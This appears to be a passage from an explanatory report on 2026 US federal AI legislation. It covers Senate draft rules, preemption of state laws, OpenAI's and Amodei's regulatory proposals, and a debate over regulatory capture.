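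The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has called for mandatory testing before release. Cruz himself has been working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in mid-September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of the signing.

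The September draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If a federal law copied the four layers, kept them vague and overrode SB 53, companies could have weaker duties than they do now. In June, OpenAI proposed a different approach, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). That would give companies a single set of rules, though its strength would depend on which state provisions survived.

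In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. This would make much of the accord's third layer a legal duty. The government could also block risky training, a power that nobody has under the accord. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

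Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices and would find such a law easier to follow than a newcomer would. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. But Sacks's objection applies at least as well to the accord he praised, since the head of one signatory drafted it and each company writes the standards it has to meet.
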